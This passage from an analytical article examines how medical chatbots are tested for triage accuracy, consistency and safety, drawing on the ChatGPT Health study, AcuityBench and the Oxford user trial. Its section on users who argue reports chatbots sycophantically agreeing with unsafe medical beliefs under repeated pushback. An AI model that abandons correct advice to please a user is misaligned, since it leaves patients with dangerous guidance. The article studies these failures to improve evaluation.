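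Between these extremes, a developer can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Suppose a more cautious version of the chatbot cut under-triage of emergencies from 51.6% to 10%, while over-triage of home-care patients rose by ten percentage points. In the population above, it would catch 83 more emergencies but lead to 600 needless appointments, or about seven for each additional emergency caught. That seems well worth it. If only 20 of the 10,000 people had emergencies, there would be about 70 needless appointments for each additional emergency caught, and a health service short of doctors might hesitate to accept that.

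An overall accuracy score settles this trade-off by default, because it counts a missed emergency and a wasted appointment as equal errors. Testers should set one limit for under-triage of emergencies and another for over-triage, and a chatbot should have to meet both. They should also report both rates separately for the patients at most risk. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), a study of questions about breathing and lung problems, does this with newer models. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all cases and 8% of high-risk ones, while Grok 4.1 under-triaged 13.3% and 22%.

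### The reviewers' objections

Nature Medicine published the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies alongside the study, and they already contain much of the later argument. One reviewer doubted that emergencies matter much for a product like this, because people with a real emergency are more likely to call an ambulance. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the chatbot is available at all hours and does not turn emergencies away, and that OpenAI's own HealthBench includes emergency referrals. They are surely right that some people will ask the chatbot in an emergency, and the man with asthma might be one of them because he doesn't know he is in danger.

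The same reviewer pointed out that nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled what consumers write. The reply was that tidy, complete information makes the test easier, so the error rates are probably a lower bound on those in real use. That may often be true, but the diabetic patient in the study got safer advice when the chatbot had less information about him. The argument also holds only if the prompt itself caused none of the errors.

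Another reviewer said that the prompts did not look like anything a real patient would write, and that the forced letter might hide hedged or conditional advice. The reviewer suggested letting the chatbot answer freely and assigning the replies to the four levels afterwards. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the letter because it makes results reproducible and leaves no room for later interpretation. They acknowledged that they had tried no other prompt, and listed the forced letter among the study's limitations.

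In the second round this reviewer returned to the emergencies, objecting that they covered only two conditions, asthma and ketoacidosis, and that the chatbot seemed to do better than the paper suggested when the textbook cases were included. The reviewer also argued that the chatbot hadn't really been tested 960 times, since most of the variations made little difference to the result. The authors agreed with both points and added a sentence saying that nobody had yet tested whether the failure extends to other acute conditions. They kept the 52% figure in the abstract but changed the title, which had referred to "consumer-facing artificial intelligence" in general, so that it named only ChatGPT Health.

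OpenAI told Pulse, a British news site for doctors, that it welcomed independent research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. It also said that it continually updates the model. The objection about typical use is fair, but it would be stronger if OpenAI had published triage results from such use.

Not every system does badly on the test. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes to OpenEvidence, a product for clinicians, and found that it leaned towards caution (*OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*).

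### The re-run in March

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University in Sydney then tried what the reviewer had suggested. One member of the group, Enrico Coiera, had co-written the 2018 letter to The Lancet that criticized Babylon's claims. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, so they tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google directly.

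The version they released in March used 17 scenarios that language models had written under a physician's direction. Five models answered them both under the original study's constraints and in free text after an ordinary patient-style message. Accuracy was 63.6% with the constraints and 70.1% without.

The asthma case showed a much larger effect. The researchers kept the medical content the same and changed only the answer format, running each model 25 times in each format. When the models had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended emergency care every time. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

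The re-run did not use the original vignettes, so it could not confirm that the forced letter had caused the failure or that the models understood the danger, though its results suggested both. The new ketoacidosis patient, for example, had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing fast, so he was much more obviously ill than the thirsty young man in the first study. The patient-style messages also differed from the constrained prompts in several ways, so the higher overall accuracy cannot be attributed to the answer format alone.

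The March version also reported a case in which free text made the advice less urgent. The researchers took one variant of the original asthma vignette, without test results, and removed the exam-style instructions step by step. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash recommended emergency care when given the full original prompt, but none of the five models did so in either of two attempts when only the patient's own information was left.

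### The re-run in October

The October version tests six models on the basic variant of all 60 original vignettes. The team had a language model rewrite each vignette as a patient might have written it, without adding or removing facts. A physician who had not seen any of the models' replies then checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or made the case sound more or less urgent.

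Each model answered each case twice in the three formats below. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as judges and assigned every free-text reply, including their own, to one of the four levels.

| Patient's message | Required answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One letter, with an explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
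| Patient-style rewrite | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style rewrite | One letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

In a fourth format, the researchers kept the original wording and removed only the exam-style instructions. Accuracy was 80.6%, practically the same as with the full prompt.

Free-text answers no longer improved triage and were slightly worse overall than answers to the original prompt. GPT-5.3 Instant and the two Claude models did worse, while the other three barely changed. The models did best when they received a natural message and had to answer with a letter. For the emergencies, measured under-triage more than doubled when the models answered the same patient message in free text instead of with a letter.

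These emergency figures are based on the same two patients as the original 52%, so they have the same weakness. With the original prompt, all eight errors came from the asthma vignette without test results. Testing six models can show that a problem isn't limited to one product, but two patients are still too few to represent emergencies in general.

Comparing the general models with ChatGPT Health is also difficult. In the basic variants, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues treat this 25% rate as the fair comparison for their own figures. That error was on the asthma vignette with findings. ChatGPT Health got the other asthma vignette wrong in 15 of 16 variants, so the basic variant must have been the one it got right. A comparison based on one reply per vignette can depend on this kind of luck. The October results therefore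 show that the answer format matters a great deal, but not that ChatGPT Health was safe.

### How "today" becomes an error

Every free-text reply that counted as under-triage in the October version had told the patient to get care the same day. The four-level scale has no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "now", and the judges counted same-day advice as "within 24–48 hours".

Telling the man with asthma to go to an urgent care clinic this afternoon is much better advice than telling him to book an appointment for the day after tomorrow, but both get a C. That makes the 50% look worse than it is. Same-day advice could still be unsafe for him, because a few hours could matter if his breathing is starting to fail, and the clinic might only send him on to the hospital. Before they see any replies, testers need to decide on medical grounds whether same-day care is soon enough in each case.

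A chatbot might also give conditional advice, telling the same man to see a doctor today but to call an ambulance if he can't finish a sentence. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so this reply would also get a C. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of free-text replies made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. As in HealthBench, the test ends before the patient can answer, so the chatbot can't change its advice in response.

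Conditional advice does not deserve full credit, however, because it leaves the patient to judge whether the condition applies. If the condition is being unable to speak in full sentences, a frightened man may decide that he still can. The only way to find out how a patient would judge is to continue the conversation, ideally with a person.

The researchers also had a physician label 24 free-text replies, many of them chosen because they were hard to classify. The two judges agreed on only 13 of the 24. The physician then looked again at 15 replies where the labels conflicted or fell outside the reference range, and agreed with at least one judge every time about what the chatbot had literally recommended. But the physician's own view of what the patient should do matched the original reference answer in only 6 of the 15, so much of the apparent disagreement about the chatbots was about the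 right care.

### The same pattern across 914 cases

Two patients are too few to show whether free text generally makes advice less urgent. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 914 cases from five public sources, including HealthBench, the vignettes from the 2015 audit of symptom checkers, the ChatGPT Health vignettes and messages people posted on Reddit. Twelve models answered every case twice, once by choosing a letter and once in a conversational reply, which GPT-4.1 then assigned to one of the same four levels.

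For all twelve models, over-triage was lower in conversation and under-triage was higher. When the two formats led to different levels, the conversational reply was the less urgent one 91% of the time. Three of the models show how much an accuracy score can conceal:

| Model | Accuracy, letter → conversation | Over-triage, letter → conversation | Under-triage, letter → conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
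| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% → 71.9% | 7.7% → 2.5% | 7.1% → 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% → 77.2% | 14.2% → 4.9% | 8.5% → 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% → 78.0% | 25.1% → 8.0% | 4.2% → 14.0% |

GPT-5.4 has the same accuracy in both formats, but it under-triages twice as often in conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash looks better in conversation, although it misses more urgent cases. Claude Opus 4.7 ranks first of the twelve models with letters, but in conversation it is well behind Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranks first.

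In emergencies, the conversational replies often began with mild advice, such as contacting a doctor, and listed the reasons to go to hospital further down. GPT-4.1's readings of such replies are open to question, but they matched human readers' at least as often as the human readers' matched each other (73% of the time). Requiring the chatbot to answer with a letter seems, on average, to hide missed emergencies, although critics of the ChatGPT Health study suspected that it created them. The asthma experiment from March is an exception, so a developer can't assume that either format gives the worse result for a particular model or patient.

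Physicians agreed less in AcuityBench than in the ChatGPT Health study, where agreement was nearly perfect. Five emergency physicians rated each of AcuityBench's 667 cases, and on 217 of them they agreed barely more than they would have by chance. More than a third of the Reddit messages fell into this group. Doctors agree more easily about cases that colleagues have written with guidelines in mind than about what people actually post. Linzmayer and colleagues report the disputed cases separately, which is better than assigning them a single answer or discarding them.

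### What an acuity test has to specify

The most basic requirement is enough different emergencies. By the formula given earlier, a chatbot would have to handle 60 independently chosen emergency scenarios without failure to show, at 95% confidence, that it fails on fewer than 5% of such scenarios. Showing a failure rate below 1% would take about 300. Variants of the same patient help check consistency but don't count towards these totals. The set should include many patients like the man with asthma, who is getting worse but doesn't yet look desperately ill, because textbook cases may be easier.

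The scale needs a level for same-day care. Clinicians who did not write the vignettes should set the reference answers and specify in advance for which patients same-day care would be too late. They also have to decide how to score a reply that gives mild main advice but correctly states when to seek more urgent care. One reasonable rule is to record the main recommendation and those conditions separately, then supply the missing fact, continue the conversation, and score the final recommendation.

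The main result should come from free-text replies, because those are what users receive. Making the model choose a triage letter is still a useful and easy extra check. If it chooses the emergency letter but answers the same message with a reply that understates the urgency, the developer knows that the model can recognize the emergency but communicates it poorly.

Testers have to examine the finished product, including its standing instructions, because a result for a model tested on its own may not hold for the chatbot that a company builds on it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a long instruction to the patient-style messages, telling each model to act as an experienced clinician doing triage at a distance. Compared with plain free text, the instruction raised GPT-5.3 Instant's score from 74.2% to 90.0% but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 80.8% to 66.7%.

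The limits for under-triage and over-triage also have to be set before the test begins. Ramaswamy and colleagues set no pass mark, and neither did OpenAI when it launched the product. Without one, readers can use 52%, 17% or 3% to support whatever they already believed about health chatbots.

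## Checking whether the advice stays the same

A chatbot may stay within its limits for under-triage and over-triage on one run of a test and exceed them on the next. Testers can check whether its advice changes when someone repeats a question, rewords it, adds a medically irrelevant detail, or argues. The table applies these four checks to the woman with the sudden headache.

| Check | What the tester does | Usual score |
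|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Sends her message several times, each in a new conversation | Share of cases that get the same disposition every time |
| Rewording | Gives the same facts as a short note, then as a long, worried paragraph | Share of cases that get the same disposition in every wording |
| Irrelevant detail | Adds that her sister blames stress, or changes her race | Share of replies that differ from the original, and in which direction |
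| Pushback | Objects to the advice without giving any new facts | Share of conversations in which the chatbot gives in, and how soon |

*Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* measured how much GPT-4's decisions varied when the same prompt was repeated (repeatability) and when the prompt was changed (reproducibility). The researchers ran each combination of 391 simulated disaster patients and nine prompts ten times, for 35,190 triage decisions. The repeated runs show how much the model varies when nothing changes. Without them, a tester who gets a different answer after rewording a question can't tell whether the new wording caused it.

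### Repeating the question

Suppose two chatbots each give the right disposition 95% of the time on average. The first makes its errors at random, so its chance of getting a question right in eight independent runs in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The second is always right on 95 questions out of 100 and always wrong on the other five. Over eight runs, the first would be right every time on about 66 of the 100 questions, and the second on 95.

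The two chatbots are equally risky for people who ask only once. But someone who asks the first one about a recurring problem eight times has a one-in-three chance of getting at least one wrong answer, and someone who dislikes its advice can keep asking until it gives advice they prefer. The second chatbot's mistakes are easier for a developer to find, since asking the right question once exposes them, but asking again won't help the people affected.

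The respiratory study described earlier, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested three chatbots twice on the same 150 questions, about ten days apart. ChatGPT-5.5's two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions, compared with 89.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% for Grok 4.1. Grok gave inconsistent answers to 23 questions. The researchers used the public websites, where a company can change the model without notice, so updates may account for some of the differences.

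Two runs can easily miss a rare but dangerous answer. If a chatbot gives such an answer to a question 10% of the time, two runs will miss it 81% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a set of 300 emergency scenarios, that would mean 8,700 replies, which is practical only if a model grades them.

### Psychiatric triage by 15 chatbots

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot can also be consistently wrong. Microsoft, which makes a competing health chatbot, employs two of the researchers, and the lead author is a contractor for the company. GPT-5.4 wrote 112 psychiatric vignettes, split equally among four levels of urgency: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment. A psychiatrist checked the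 vignettes, and Claude Opus 4.6 turned each one into a message from the patient or someone close to them, including every fact needed for triage. Each chatbot then chose a level for each patient.

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Two models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, made 14 of the 23 errors. Seven of the 15 chatbots missed the same emergency, a patient with severe panic disorder who had barely eaten for five days and was not safe alone. The chatbots often justified these errors by pointing out that the patient was not violent or had no suicidal intent, although other facts in the message made the case an emergency.

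Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended more urgent care than the patient needed. Accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 71.8% across the chatbots, and averaged only 19.6% for patients who needed an assessment within a week. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because two clinicians who rated the same vignette chose the same level of urgency only 63% of the time.

Weilnhammer and colleagues then sent the same messages twice more to the 13 chatbots that were still available. All three answers agreed in 91.1% of cases, but accuracy was only 50.6%. Taking the majority of the three answers raised it to 51.7%. The researchers had set the models to answer with little randomness, so consumer products may be less consistent.

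Regular errors are easier to correct. For each chatbot, the researchers worked out a fixed rule that converted the level it chose into a more accurate one. When they applied the rules to newly worded messages about the same patients, average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and no chatbot caught fewer emergencies. They did not test the rules on new patients, for whom the gain might be smaller.

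A test that rewards only consistency can score mostly wrong advice above mostly right advice. In the ChatGPT Health study, when the chatbot was given only the symptoms and history of the man with asthma, it recommended too little urgency in 15 of 16 variants. If consistency is the share of pairs of replies that agree, his case scores 88%. The diabetic patient with laboratory results got the right advice in 11 of 16 variants, but that case scores only 54%. A better measure is the share of cases in which every reply is correct, because a chatbot can't raise it by repeating a mistake.

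### Rewording the question

Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested the chatbots on patient messages written by GPT-5.4 instead of Claude Opus 4.6. The chatbots' average accuracy changed by only 0.8 percentage points. This is mildly reassuring, but advice to individual patients can change without moving the average if as many answers get better as get worse. Language models wrote both sets of messages, and the original ones had a median length of 564 words, far longer and more complete than what most people would type when ill.

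Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, varied the wording much more. They wrote each of 19 mental health cases as a clinician's abbreviated notes, a relative's plain description, and a patient's hurried message with misspellings and missing apostrophes. They put five questions about each version to 41 models, three times each, and collected 35,055 replies. The recommendations depended on who seemed to be asking. Many models answered the clinician's version with something like a specialist's consultation and gave simpler, more hedged advice in reply to the patient's and relative's versions.

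Part of that difference is reasonable, since a patient can't write a prescription and may not know the technical terms. But the writing style changed along with the speaker, so the experiment can't show whether the advice differed because the speaker was a patient or because the message was carelessly typed. Giving different advice because of careless typing would be harder to defend. The researchers also set no reference answers, so their results don't show which version of the advice was better.

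In the Oxford trial, volunteers acted out medical scenarios, and two of them sent GPT-4o very similar messages about the same brain haemorrhage. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean, Payne and colleagues present this as an extreme example of inconsistency in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

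However, only the person who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. That fact matters medically, so it could justify different advice. But the reply to the other person was still wrong, because their symptoms were already alarming enough to need urgent attention. If GPT-4o had asked how quickly the pain began, both conversations could have ended with the same advice. The researchers chose this pair because it was striking, so it does not show how often this happens.

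### A reassuring relative

Ramaswamy and colleagues used the 16 variants of each ChatGPT Health vignette to check the effect of details that should not matter. In half of the variants, a friend or relative played down the symptoms. This tested for anchoring, in which an early suggestion has too much influence on a later judgement. For the 30 edge cases, where either of two neighbouring levels was acceptable, they counted how often the chatbot's choice differed from its choice in the basic variant.

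The choice shifted in 32 of 240 replies (13.3%) with the remark, compared with 8 of 240 (3.3%) without it. The effect was statistically significant (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

According to the study's abstract, most shifts were towards less urgent care, but only 21 of 40 were, and the 40 include eight that occurred without the remark. Of the 32 shifts with the remark, 30 stayed within the acceptable levels. The remark clearly made the advice less stable, but the evidence that it pushed the chatbot towards less urgent care is much weaker.

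Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that anchoring affected only the edge cases because clear symptoms leave less room for influence. That is plausible, but they measured the two groups differently. They counted any shift in the edge cases, but in the clear cases they counted only under-triage of patients who needed care immediately or within 48 hours. These patients were under-triaged slightly less often with the remark (15 of 112 replies) than without it (20 of 112). That comparison would not have shown shifts towards more urgent care.

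### Race and sex

In the same group of clear cases, the chatbot under-triaged white patients in 16 of 112 replies and Black patients in 19 of 112. The counts were also 16 for men and 19 for women. Neither difference was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence of fairness, because the results are compatible with under-triage being from about 8 percentage points less common to 14 points more common among Black patients.

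The diabetic patient's case shows how little a few replies can settle. With laboratory results included, the chatbot under-triaged this patient in four of eight replies when the message said the patient was Black, and in one of eight when it did not mention race. That looks alarming, but if five errors fell at random among 16 replies, a split at least this uneven would happen 28% of the time. (White patients' messages never mentioned race, so the study strictly compared naming a race with leaving it out.)

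To establish fairness, testers would have to decide beforehand how large a difference they could accept, then show that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. If the limit is three percentage points and about 15% of replies under-triage the patient, they would need about 1,100 independent replies per group, even if the observed difference were zero. That is roughly ten times as many as the study had, and the replies would also need to come from far more than the 14 vignettes behind these figures.

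### Stated confidence and crisis messages

Confidence ratings would be useful if people could use them to tell which advice to doubt. ChatGPT Health's average stated confidence was 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. Even that small gap seems to be due to some cases being easier than others. When Ramaswamy and colleagues compared replies about the same vignette, higher confidence did not predict a correct answer. The odds ratio for each extra ten points of confidence was 0.78, with an interval of 0.39 to 1.54, so there could still be a modest relationship in either direction. In the psychiatric study, the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including those for all 23 missed emergencies.

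ChatGPT can also display a banner linking to a crisis line, separately from the model's reply. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for this banner in seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. Each scenario had a version with test results and one without, making 14 vignettes, and each vignette had 16 variants. The banner appeared with 41 of the 224 responses (18%), all from four vignettes. In one scenario, it appeared every time when the message had no test results and never when the message included normal results. In another, it appeared every time when the message included results and 44% of the time when it didn't.

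The study describes this pattern as the reverse of what the risk called for. The banner appeared in 17% of responses in the highest-risk group of scenarios, 24% in the middle group and 6% in the lowest. But within each group, it appeared in only one scenario, so the data better support calling the banner unpredictable than reversed. A missing banner doesn't mean the reply was unsafe. In the scenario where normal results made the banner disappear, the chatbot still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours every time.

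In 12 of the 14 vignettes, the banner appeared either in all 16 variants or in none. A tester who changed only the patient's race or a relative's remark would have thought the banner fairly consistent. The inconsistency became obvious only when the researchers added or removed test results, which is a good reason to vary more than the usual details. A tester who ran the model without the rest of the product would not have seen the banner.

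### When the user argues

People often object to medical advice, especially if it means going to hospital. A model that gives up a correct answer to please the user is being sycophantic. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models on 600 scripted conversations in which a user holds an unsafe medical belief and sends five increasingly forceful messages. Some users want an unsuitable medicine, some want to treat themselves at home, and some resist getting care for worrying symptoms. A physician checked the safe answer for every case, and another language model judged the replies.

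| User's message | Replies agreeing with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|
| 1. Asks about the belief | 5.9% |
| 2. Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3. Says friends or family agree | 39.0% |
| 4. Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| 5. Demands agreement | 75.7% |

The dip at the third message is weak evidence of improvement because 46.3% of replies at that point were too vague to count as either safe or unsafe. At least one unsafe reply appeared in 86.8% of all conversations, and in 91.0% of those where users were resisting care for their symptoms, the situation that matters most for triage. GPT-5.4-Mini did best but still agreed with the unsafe belief at some point in half of its conversations. An instruction not to be sycophantic reduced the share of unsafe replies from 58.0% to 43.9%.

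Testing only first replies would have made these models look safe. But the exact rates depend on the test's design. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so the user kept arguing even after a persuasive reply. The messages also always came in the same order, so the jump at the second message may have happened because it was the first objection, regardless of what the user cited. The judge counted a reply as unsafe if it gave warnings but still helped the user go ahead, which is sensible but stricter than some graders would be.

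Most of the 20 models were small or older open models, and most ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the rates may be much higher than those of the leading consumer chatbots. More reasoning delayed the first unsafe reply by an average of 1.8 messages for GPT-OSS-20B, but made it come sooner for Phi-4-Mini.

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in 1,425 simulated emergency visits, in which patients pressed for care that medical guidelines advise against. Some models gave in every time, while two never did. Seven gave in less than 10% of the time. Developers can evidently build models that resist this pressure, but the test concerned demands for too much care, and a model might respond differently to a patient who wants too little.

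### When the advice ought to change

A model can also stick to its advice when it should change it. If the woman with the headache objects that the pain came on within seconds, that new fact should change the chatbot's advice. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes an earlier test, SycEval, for counting every change in correctness after a challenge as sycophancy, even when a model corrects a wrong answer for a good reason. SycEval reports harmful and helpful changes separately but includes both in its overall sycophancy rate. *FIGS* distinguishes giving in to pressure from responding to a valid challenge.

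A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital, whatever their symptoms, would pass all four checks. Testers can catch this by pairing each change that shouldn't affect the advice with one that should. In the headache case, they could add the sister's remark about stress in one version and make the pain mild and gradual, with no stiff neck, in another. The advice should stay the same in the first version and become less urgent in the second.

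The direction of the change matters too. Laboratory results that confirmed the diabetic patient's ketoacidosis sometimes made ChatGPT Health's advice less urgent, which they should never have done.

Clinicians have to decide which details matter for each case, because few details are irrelevant in every case. A patient's sex may be irrelevant to a sore throat but very important for abdominal pain, where the chatbot has to consider pregnancy. A relative who says the patient is probably just stressed adds little, but one who says the patient has become confused may be describing an emergency. Lack of transport does not make a condition less urgent, but it should change the practical advice, because someone who can't get to the emergency department may need an ambulance.

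## The Oxford trial: 1,298 people deciding with and without a chatbot

The tests described so far end when the chatbot gives its advice. In the Oxford trial, Bean and colleagues measured what people decided after receiving that advice, and compared their decisions with those of people who looked for answers in their usual way. They ran the trial between August and October 2024 and published it in Nature Medicine in February 2026.

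### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that start at home. The conditions were bleeding around the brain, a blood clot in the lung, pneumonia, gallstones, kidney stone pain, ulcerative colitis, anaemia, tinnitus, allergic rhinitis and a common cold. The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed which of five options was correct: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions they would consider for each scenario and marked the dangerous ones as "red flags". Their combined lists were used as the reference answers for conditions.

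In one scenario, the participant played a 20-year-old student who got a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The text also described his degree course, habits and medical history. Every scenario contained unneeded details like these, so participants had to work out which facts mattered, as they would with a real illness.

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and chose them to resemble the national population. Each person worked through up to two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned 340 people to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 343 to Meta's Llama 3 and 314 to Command R+, a model from the company Cohere that searches the web before it answers. These participants had to send at least one message per scenario and could continue for as long as they liked. The other 301 were the control group and could use any source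 they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. The researchers kept recruiting until every group had given 600 responses.

For each scenario, participants said which health service they needed and why, naming every condition they considered relevant. Their choice of service was correct only if it exactly matched the doctors' choice. Their answer about conditions was correct if at least one condition matched the reference list.

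The researchers registered the design and main analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. They later added tests of the models alone to help explain their findings. A technical fault left some participants without a reply from the chatbot. The researchers replaced 98 of these participants, so the results describe chatbots that were working properly.

### What people concluded

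When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario and asked the two questions directly, the models did far better than the people who used them.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right disposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% in every group | under 44.2% in every group |

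The control group was more likely than any of the three chatbot groups to name a relevant condition. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name a red flag.

The chatbot groups did not differ significantly from the control group on dispositions. Judging from the test statistics, each chatbot group was within two percentage points of the control group, with a margin of error of nearly six points. A large benefit or harm is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a modest one. A trial would need about 1,550 responses per group, more than twice as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 43% to 48% in correct dispositions.

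Summaries of the trial have blurred the difference between these two results. The paper's abstract describes the chatbot users as "no better than the control group" on both measures, which understates how much worse they did at naming conditions. On their research group's website, Bean and colleagues write that people are "better off not using chatbots". That is fair for naming conditions, but the trial found no such advantage in deciding where to seek care, which matters more for safety.

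People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgently the patient needed care. GPT-4o users rated the cases slightly more urgent than the control group did. In a random pairing of a GPT-4o user with a control participant, the GPT-4o user would have chosen the more urgent option about 54% of the time, counting ties as half. This difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The trial gives little evidence that chatbots frighten people into going to hospital or help them catch emergencies they would otherwise miss.

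The models also often recommended the wrong level of care. Even if every participant had given the model the whole scenario and followed its answer, an average of 44% of these decisions would still have been wrong. The differences between models largely disappeared when people used them. Tested alone, GPT-4o recommended the right level of care 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3, but the results for people using the two models can't have differed by more than about three points. A developer who chose between them based on the model-only result would have expected a benefit that users did not get.

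Users' opinions would also have been misleading. After the trial, people in the GPT-4o group were more willing than those in the control group to recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, although they had made no better decisions and named fewer relevant conditions.

### Where the right answer got lost

To find out where correct answers were lost, Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract every condition the chatbots mentioned in the conversations. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. These figures are well below the models' results when given the full text, but about twice the share of participants who put a relevant condition in their final answer. The chatbots therefore lacked information during the conversations, and many participants then left out relevant conditions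 that the chatbots had mentioned.

The researchers also read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked, and nine never did. With so few transcripts, the true share of incomplete first messages could be from about 36% to 70%.

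One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, attributes about half of the mistakes to user error of this kind. That label is harsh, because the participants had no medical training and did not know which details mattered. Bean told the newspaper that users shouldn't necessarily have to write the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do.

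The chatbots also made mistakes. Two chatbots gave too much weight to a side detail that the user had typed, "pre-eclampsia" in one conversation and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In two cases, a chatbot gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. One told a user in Britain to call part of a US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. The chatbots could also give opposite advice in response to similar descriptions, as the paired messages about the brain haemorrhage showed.

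Some participants made the chatbot's task harder by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. One deliberately held back information to check the chatbot's suggestions against it. Others managed well. When Llama 3 misread the symptoms in the kidney stone scenario, one participant steered the conversation back and reached the right conclusion.

When a chatbot suggested the right condition, it usually suggested wrong ones too. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the chatbots' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

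A person who reads that her headache could be a migraine, a tension headache or a bleed has no medical basis for choosing among them, and the chatbot may have given each the same space. Two participants seem to have relied on how the chatbot came across, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### Matched exam questions

Bean and colleagues also checked whether exam questions could have predicted these failures. For each scenario, they selected MedQA questions that mentioned conditions on its reference list, 236 questions in total. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates.

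In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than its users' accuracy on conditions. In 26 of them, it was also higher than their accuracy on dispositions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

The exam scores were useless for predicting users' results because the two were largely unrelated. Good scores on gallstone questions did not mean that people with the gallstones scenario would do well. Some difference in level is unsurprising, since choosing a lettered diagnosis is easier than deciding what to do about a stomach ache. If the difference were constant, a developer could subtract it.

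That lack of relationship may be partly noise. Tinnitus had only six questions and bleeding around the brain had ten, and a model that gets eight out of ten right could have a true accuracy between about 49% and 94%. A larger exam might have shown a weak relationship, but it would still have measured the models' knowledge, which was already close to complete for these ten conditions and so could hardly explain why users failed on some and not on others. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with simulated patients, whose results did not predict the human results well either.

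### Dividing up the gap

Raman and colleagues used the trial's data to estimate how much each difference between a benchmark and real use contributes to the fall from 95% to 34% in naming a relevant condition. They treat the gap as a sum:

performance in use − performance on the benchmark = Γ₁ + Γ₂ + Γ₃

The paper starts from the benchmark and replaces its assumptions, one at a time, with what happens in use. Each Γ (gamma) is the change in performance from one replacement. The last column below, which is not in the paper, gives each result as a share of the one before.

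| What counts as the test | Relevant condition named | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers the doctors' full text | 95% | – | – |
| The model answers a single message in a participant's own words | 83% | 12 | 87% |
| The model takes part in the whole conversation | 64% | 19 | 77% |
| The participant gives the final answer | 34% | 30 | 53% |

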